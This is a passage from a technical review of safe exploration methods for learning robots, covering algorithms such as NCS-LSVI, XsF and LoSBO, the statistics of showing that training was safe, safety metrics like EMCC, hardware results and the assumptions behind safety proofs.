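One such jump would be manageable, but the jump can happen at a different weight in each state. The usual proof uses a limited list of representative sets of predictions to approximate every set the algorithm might make. Roknilamouki and colleagues construct an example in which each state's jump requires another entry, so the list is at least as long as the number of states. A car whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many states, so its list would be infinite.

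NCS-LSVI avoids this with its initial phase of small changes, in which the car spends $K'$ episodes trying random actions at a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the known safe one. These actions are safe because the proof assumes a bound on the size of the weights, which keeps the cost below $\tau$ within that distance. By the end of the phase, the estimate of the weights is accurate enough that small changes in it can't exclude an action whose cost is clearly below the limit. Only actions close to the limit can still be excluded, and the proof assumes that the available actions have no gap there, so the best permitted action can shift slightly but not jump.

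In the proceedings version of their paper, Roknilamouki and colleagues give this bound on the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy:

$$\tilde{O}\left(\Big(1+\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)\sqrt{\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)\, d^3 H^4 K}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $K$ is the number of episodes, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and slowly growing terms. Like SOOPER's bound, this bound grows with the square root of $K$, but it quadruples when $H$ doubles.

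The full theorem also counts the reward lost during the initial phase, which can be long. With the paper's simulation settings (six features, three steps per episode and $\varepsilon = 0.1$) and $\delta = 0.05$, one of the two conditions on $K'$ alone requires about 28,000 episodes.

The simulated car had to merge at a junction, and the team tried initial phases of 1, 300 and 2,000 episodes. After the 2,000-episode phase, the total loss grew more slowly than the number of episodes, a sign that the car had learned the best safe policy. The car stayed in its lane with all three phase lengths.

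The pretrained collision module created the gap by forbidding a range of speeds at the first step, so the car was given the gap in advance and learned only how to stay in its lane on the far side. The algorithm could not have learned the gap with these features, because a linear cost allows everything on one side of a single flat boundary. The result is useful when the missing actions are known in advance and the robot has to learn a simpler constraint, but it doesn't help a robot find an unknown obstacle.

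### Accepting a few failures

If the robot has no fallback and no model that extends across the gap, its engineer may decide to risk some failures. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents XsF, an algorithm that works within limits on the number of failures and the total number of trials. It doesn't need a safe starting point.

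Before each trial, XsF sets a required probability of safety $\rho$ between 1% and 99%. It converts $\rho$ to a position $z$ on a standard bell curve and updates it as follows:

$$z \leftarrow z + (z_{\text{safe}} - z)\,\frac{F}{B} + (z_{\text{risk}} - z)\,\frac{B}{2T}$$

$F$ is 1 if the last trial failed and 0 otherwise, $B$ is the number of failures left, and $T$ is the number of trials left. The targets $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{risk}}$ correspond to 99% and 1%.

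Suppose the required probability is 10%, and a trial fails with 90 trials still to go. The requirement rises only to about 18% if nine failures remain in the budget, but to 99% if one remains. It slowly falls again during a run of safe trials. Whenever it is 50% or lower, XsF stops enforcing it as a strict limit and instead weights each setting's promise by its chance of being safe, which allows XsF to jump to a distant region.

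Marco and colleagues tested XsF on a six-dimensional mathematical problem with many separate unsafe areas, allowing 10 failures in 100 trials. XsF completed an average of 90 safe trials. EIC and another method completed 68 and 61, because they had to stop once they had used up their 10 failures. XsF also found better solutions on average. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 15 failures allowed in 100 trials, XsF found a better controller than either of the other methods.

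Failures can still exceed the budget. Once it runs out, XsF requires each trial to be safe with a probability of 99%. If 30 trials remain and each only just meets that requirement, there is a 26% chance of at least one more failure. The budget also doesn't limit how bad the failures are.

Accepting failures makes sense for a robot like the Open Ant, whose broken leg took ten minutes to repair. For such a robot, recovering from a few falls may well take less time than running the hundred extra trials that GoSafe needed. Accepting failures makes no sense near people, or when a single crash could destroy the robot.

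Some theoretical work makes a similar trade. Roknilamouki and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues that doesn't need a known safe action but allows violations. Their total grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

### Getting someone to vouch for the other side

Failures in a simulator don't damage the real robot. Li and colleagues use data from a related task, such as a simulation of the same robot, to learn about safe regions that the real robot hasn't visited. Their model learns both tasks together and estimates how similar they are.

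Suppose the simulated robot passes the pillar at −0.8 with a margin of 0.3 m. Before any data, the model expects an average margin of zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, both in simulation and in reality. If the correlation between the two is $r$, a cautious estimate of the real margin, two standard deviations below the average, is

$$0.3\,r - 2 \times 0.3\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

With $r = 0.95$, this is about 10 cm, so the robot can try the other side. With $r = 0.8$ it is −12 cm, so the robot has to stay where it is.

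In experiments, this approach explored several disconnected safe regions and needed less data than methods that learned from the real task alone. However, the robot estimates how well the simulator matches reality using only real trials from its own side. If the simulator is accurate there but leaves out a chair on the other side, a high correlation makes the robot overconfident in the simulator's predictions for that side.

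The owner can check for the chair and drive the robot past the pillar once at −0.8. This gives the robot a second safe starting point, so it can use SafeOpt on both sides. Li and colleagues describe having to get safe data from experts for each region as a practical drawback. One drive is enough for the pillar, but with a controller that has many settings, the expert may not know how many safe regions there are or where to look for them.

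### Settling for the best policy within reach

A robot can also stay within its own safe region. Like SBSRL, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* guarantees near-optimal performance only among policies connected to those the robot already knows are safe. It argues that to find the others, the robot would have to run policies that might be unsafe. GoSafe shows that a robot can sometimes run such policies without violating a constraint, but only where a fallback is available throughout the trial.

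A robot that stays in its first safe region may lose little. With the goal at (2, 0), the routes on either side of the pillar are equally good. With the goal at (2, −1), the route through (0, 0.8) is about 4.8 m long, compared with 4.2 m through (0, −0.8). An extra 60 or 70 cm per trip may not justify any risk. On the Furuta pendulum, the second region was only slightly better than the first, but for the simulated Franka arm, staying in the first region meant almost no improvement.

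The robot can't tell from within its own region which of these situations it is in. A simulator can give the engineer a rough idea beforehand, as the grid of settings did for the Franka arm. If the simulated gain is small, the engineer can choose not to try to reach the other region.

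## How much evidence shows that training was safe?

A robot that has driven 100 episodes without touching the pillar may just have been lucky. If it fails with probability $p$ in each episode and the episodes are independent, its chance of a clean record over $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

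For 100 episodes this is 2.95%, so at 95% confidence the robot could still hit the pillar once every 34 episodes. *Physical AI* gives the limits for smaller tests: 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires all 3,000 episodes calculated earlier to be clean. If the robot fails once, it needs about 4,700 episodes in total, with no second failure.

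The team can't simply restart the count after a failure. A robot that fails once in 1,000 episodes has a 5% chance of a clean stretch of 3,000, so a team that keeps restarting will eventually get one. (If the team has fixed the cause, it is testing a different robot and a new count is fair.)

Most robot experiments are much smaller than this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robot manipulation are usually limited to 10 to 60 trials. A perfect record is still consistent with a failure rate of 26% after 10 trials, or 5% after 60.

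### Episodes that aren't repetitions

The formula assumes that every episode tests the same policy. A learning robot keeps revising its policy, so 100 clean episodes may have tested 100 different policies once each. At best, they give an upper bound on the average failure rate of those policies. If 99 of the policies never hit the pillar and the last one hits it half the time, there is still a 50% chance that all 100 episodes will be clean.

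Failures during learning also tend to cluster. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plotted the violation rate during training and found that violations came in bursts when the learner met unfamiliar conditions. A long period without violations in familiar conditions is therefore little evidence that the robot will be safe when it next tries something new.

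Shared conditions cause a similar problem even when the policy is frozen. Suppose the floor is dusty on one day in five, and on those days the robot hits the pillar in half its episodes. Its overall failure rate is 10%. A hundred episodes on 100 randomly chosen days would almost certainly include a failure, but 100 episodes on a single day have an 80% chance of including none. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, warns of similar dependence between jobs that a robot does one after another, because each job starts from the state the last one left. It recommends treating the whole run as one observation or accounting for the dependence.

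The natural unit of evidence for a claim about a learning algorithm is a complete training run. Many of the proofs in earlier sections show that a whole run is safe with probability $1-\delta$. Confirming this empirically at 95% confidence takes 59 training runs, all safe, for $\delta = 0.05$ and 299 for $\delta = 0.01$. At the same confidence level, three safe runs are compatible with an algorithm that fails in 63% of runs, and five with one that fails in 45%.

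Researchers don't repeat training 59 times on a physical robot. *RoboPSer* (2026), which taught a robot to spin a pen, used one training run per configuration because each run took hours of supervised work on the hardware. It notes that other studies of learning on real robots often do the same.

### What an average hides

Suppose two robots each train for 100 episodes and spend ten steps in contact with the pillar:

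| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Episodes with a violation | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of the worst episode | 1 | 10 |
| Longest unbroken contact | 1 step | 10 steps |

Robot A brushed the pillar ten times, while robot B scraped along it once, yet their average costs are the same. If both have stopped touching the pillar by the end of training, a test of their final policies shows zero cost for each.

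Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that does separate them, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They keep the worst episode's value from each batch of data, then average the highest of these values over the first, middle and last third of training.

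The test used a simple simulation called Circle2D. A point starts to the right of a circular forbidden region and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre, which it isn't allowed to reach. The best permitted spot is at the end of a corridor cut into the left side of the circle, so the point has to go around the circle to get there. The harder levels have extra notches in the circle, where a learner can get stuck with less reward. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, an episode lasts up to 50 steps, and the cost budget is 5.

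At the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes, both spent 11% of all training steps in violation. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which means that in its bad episodes WCSAC still spent half the episode in the forbidden region without a break. WCSAC's final policy had an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's was over budget at 8.28. Someone choosing an algorithm by its final policy would therefore have picked WCSAC, despite its longer violations during training.

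The comparison probably understates the difference. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, so CPO's figure comes from the worst of the ten episodes in each batch. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

EMCC can also make a bad policy look good. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, learned to ignore the constraint and drive straight to the centre. Because that trip is short, its EMCC at the second-hardest level was 0.18, the lowest of the five algorithms tested, although its average cost was 9. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. EMCC also doesn't measure force, so a crash that wrecks the robot in one step counts the same as a one-step touch in an episode of equal length.

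Dividing by episode length matters when failures end episodes early. In a simulated hopping task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB early in training, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

### Benchmarks that look at training

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a benchmark of eight simulated tasks that runs fast enough for many repetitions. It measures violations during training as the average amount by which the cost exceeds the budget $d$, as a fraction of that budget:

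$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(C(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the policy's average episode cost after $t$ steps and $T$ is the length of training. With a budget of 25, a policy that costs 50 for the first tenth of training and 20 after that scores 0.1. Later episodes below the budget don't offset the early excess, although they would in a plain average.

P3O, an algorithm that raises its penalty whenever the policy is over budget, most often earned the highest reward among the policies that ended up safe. The team measured violations during training for four algorithms at the easiest level, and P3O had the most in nearly every task. In a task where a humanoid had to stay below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. Three of the four algorithms went over budget while learning that task, but all four finished within budget.

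Tomilin and colleagues also trained every algorithm 20 times to see how many runs a fair comparison needs. The 95% confidence interval around the average final score was about ±90% of that average with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three scores were close together by chance. Three curves from a real robot may also be similar by chance.

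This benchmark still counts only cost above the budget, so an episode with 24 contacts and a budget of 25 scores zero. It also relies on evaluation episodes, as does *CAPSULE* (2026), which ran ten after each training update and reported their results. Evaluation can miss what happens while the robot explores. If the wheeled robot aims to pass the pillar at 0.8 m with exploration noise of 20 cm, it hits the pillar in about 7% of training episodes but never in a test with the noise switched off.

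*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the number of violations during training and the point by which 90% of them had happened. These figures show whether the violations stopped or continued at a steady rate.

### Results on physical robots

The main hardware results from earlier sections look like this side by side:

| Robot and method | Given beforehand | What counted as unsafe | Training runs on the robot | Outcome |
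|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Fallback policy from a simulator | Average cost over budget, based on kinetic energy inside a tyre's outline | 5 | Average cost stayed within budget, reward roughly doubled |
| Race car, SBSRL | 25,000 steps from a safe policy | Average cost over budget, based on energy lost in collisions | 3 | Average cost stayed within budget, driving improved |
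| Franka arm, GoSafeOpt | Safe controller, smoothness limits | A trial that broke the safety constraint | 3 | No failures in 150 trials |
| Furuta pendulum, GoSafe | Safe controller, smoothness limits | Dropping the pole | 2 | Pole never dropped |
| Two arms, AutoSERL | One demonstration, tight limits on movement | Not measured | Six tasks | 50 successes in 50 tests of each task |
| H1 humanoid, Acc-CBF-QP | Trained policy, robot model, list of limits | Exceeding a joint or torque limit, or self-collision | None, policy frozen | Violations fell from 10.04 to 0.80 per second |
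| G1 humanoid and drone, RSGF-RL (Mestres and colleagues) | Simulators | For walking, a body height under 0.67 m, too much tilt or poor balance; for the drone, a collision or leaving the arena | None, 5 in simulation | Finished policies worked on both robots |

These outcomes can't be ranked, because the same event would score differently in each row. Suppose a robot lightly brushes an obstacle once and still reaches its goal. This would add almost nothing to the cost on the race car, count as a failure in a trial-based test that forbids contact, and count as a success in AutoSERL's tests.

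The robots also started with different amounts of help. The arm that fine-tuned its air hockey policy started with a trained policy, a hand-written constraint and a model of its own motion, whereas AutoSERL's arms started with a single demonstration. When a robot has a lot of help, a clean safety record may be due more to the engineers' work than to the algorithm.

GoSafeOpt has the strongest record, with 150 trials without a failure. If those trials had been independent, they would put the failure rate below 2%, but they came from only three training runs, so they are weaker evidence about the next run.

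Averaging over runs can hide a bad one. Wendl and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five runs. Suppose the budget is 10, four runs each have a cost of 5, and the fifth has a cost of 25. The mean is 9, with a standard error of 4, so the average is within budget even though the fifth run reached two and a half times the budget. Plotting the worst run next to the mean would show this without requiring any extra runs.

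### What the violation count leaves out

A supervisor with an emergency stop can keep the collision count at zero. Suppose the wheeled robot finished 100 episodes without contact, but its supervisor stopped it six times. If every stop prevented a collision, the robot's own failure rate was about 6%, and could be as high as 11.5% at 95% confidence. If none of the stops was necessary, the upper limit remains 3%. Without a record of the stops, readers can't tell which limit is closer to the truth.

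Resets also take time. If someone needs 30 seconds to return the robot to its start, 3,000 episodes take 75 hours instead of 50. A person who sets the robot down carefully may also give it easier starting positions than it would reach by itself.

Wear limits how much a robot can be tested. *RoboPSer* cut some of its tests from 50 trials to between 10 and 40 to protect the hardware and keep the motors from heating up. It reported confidence intervals to show the resulting loss of precision.

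The count may also exclude violations that occurred while a safety filter or initial policy was being trained, as it did in Oh and colleagues' tests.

### Numbers the data can't confirm

No realistic number of trials can establish a very low failure rate, so much of the evidence that training was safe has to come from proofs. These proofs depend on numbers that someone has to supply, and the data can show that such a number is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right.

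If two trials 10 cm apart have safety margins that differ by 20 cm, the margin's Lipschitz constant must be at least 2. No set of trials can rule out a larger constant, because the margin could drop more steeply between the tested points. For the wheeled robot's sideways offset, a geometric argument limits how steep the drop can be, but there may be no similar argument for a setting such as the strength of a feedback controller.

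Gaussian process methods such as SafeOpt also need a *norm bound*, a limit on how large and wiggly the unknown function can be. The bound sets the width of the error bars. It is harder to choose than a Lipschitz constant because it has no everyday meaning. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way to derive it from the information engineers normally have about a machine. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that SafeOpt has no formal guarantee with any fixed guess at the bound.

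Many teams skip the calculation and set the width of the error bars by hand. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), GoSafe used three standard deviations and GoSafeOpt used four. The safety proofs therefore don't cover those versions, and their clean hardware records are only experimental evidence of safety.

The same paper measured what a wrong width can do. It ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with a known norm of 10, allowing a failure probability of 1% in the runs that used a calculated width:

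| Width of the error bars | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Calculated with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Calculated with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

A guess four times too small produced over 13 times as many unsafe runs as the guarantee allowed. A very high guess makes the error bars so wide that the algorithm can't certify anything new and gets stuck.

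There are two main proposals for avoiding the guess. Fiedler and colleagues drop the norm bound from the safety check and rely only on a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. After measuring a margin $y$ at setting $a$, their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies every setting $a'$ with

$$y - E - L\,|a' - a| \ \ge\ 0$$

If the wheeled robot measures a margin of 0.3 m with an error of at most 5 cm, and $L = 1$, it can move its path by up to 25 cm. The Gaussian process only helps choose which certified setting to try, so its mistakes can waste time but not cause a violation. If the error bound and $L$ are correct, the guarantee is certain, not just highly probable. Both values can often be obtained from physics or a sensor's data sheet, which is probably the method's main advantage.

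*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the norm during the run. Its algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and picks a bound near the top of the range of their norms. It needs at least 93 such functions to give 95% confidence that the bound holds with 95% probability. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. The estimate can be too low if the real robot's safety drops more sharply than the random functions tend to. The method therefore replaces a number that nobody can check with an assumption that is also hard to check, but its estimate does respond to data.

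The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all require *well-calibrated* uncertainty, meaning error bars that contain the robot's true motion. SOOPER's practical version measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ. If all the networks were trained on data from a clean floor, their predictions for a dusty floor may be similar but wrong.

RSGF-RL has a similar gap, because Mestres and colleagues have no tight limits on the systematic error in its cost estimates.

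### Checks before and during a run

Before the first episode, a careful team decides what counts as a violation, how many episodes to run, when to stop, and which sensor will record violations, preferably one that the learning algorithm doesn't use. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing policies that lets a team stop early, with up to 32% fewer trials, without raising the risk of a wrong conclusion. Such a test still has to account for dependence between episodes.

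The team can then test its assumptions by holding back some recorded drives and counting how often the robot's next position falls outside the model's error bars. If the bars should contain 99% of positions, about 10 misses in 1,000 steps are normal and 40 are a warning. The check covers only places the robot has been, so passing it doesn't establish the calibration that the proofs require. The team should also test the fallback policy from the fastest and most awkward states in which it might have to take over.

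The same comparison can continue at every step of the run. One large error near an obstacle is more worrying than several small ones on open floor. A short brake test each morning can detect wear. If the wheeled robot used to stop from 1 m/s in 25 cm and now takes 30 cm, its deceleration has fallen from 2 to about 1.7 m/s², and any model that assumes at least 1.75 m/s² is wrong.

If the bound is too large, the known-safe region stops growing, but this also happens when the robot has reached the true edge of what is safe. Lowering the bound just to get the robot moving again removes the protection it was meant to provide, so the team needs an independent reason to lower it, such as a measurement of the brakes.

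If a measurement falls well outside the error bars, the team has to stop the robot, widen the bars, and recalculate the whole known-safe region before the next episode, because the algorithm used the old bars to certify every setting in that region.
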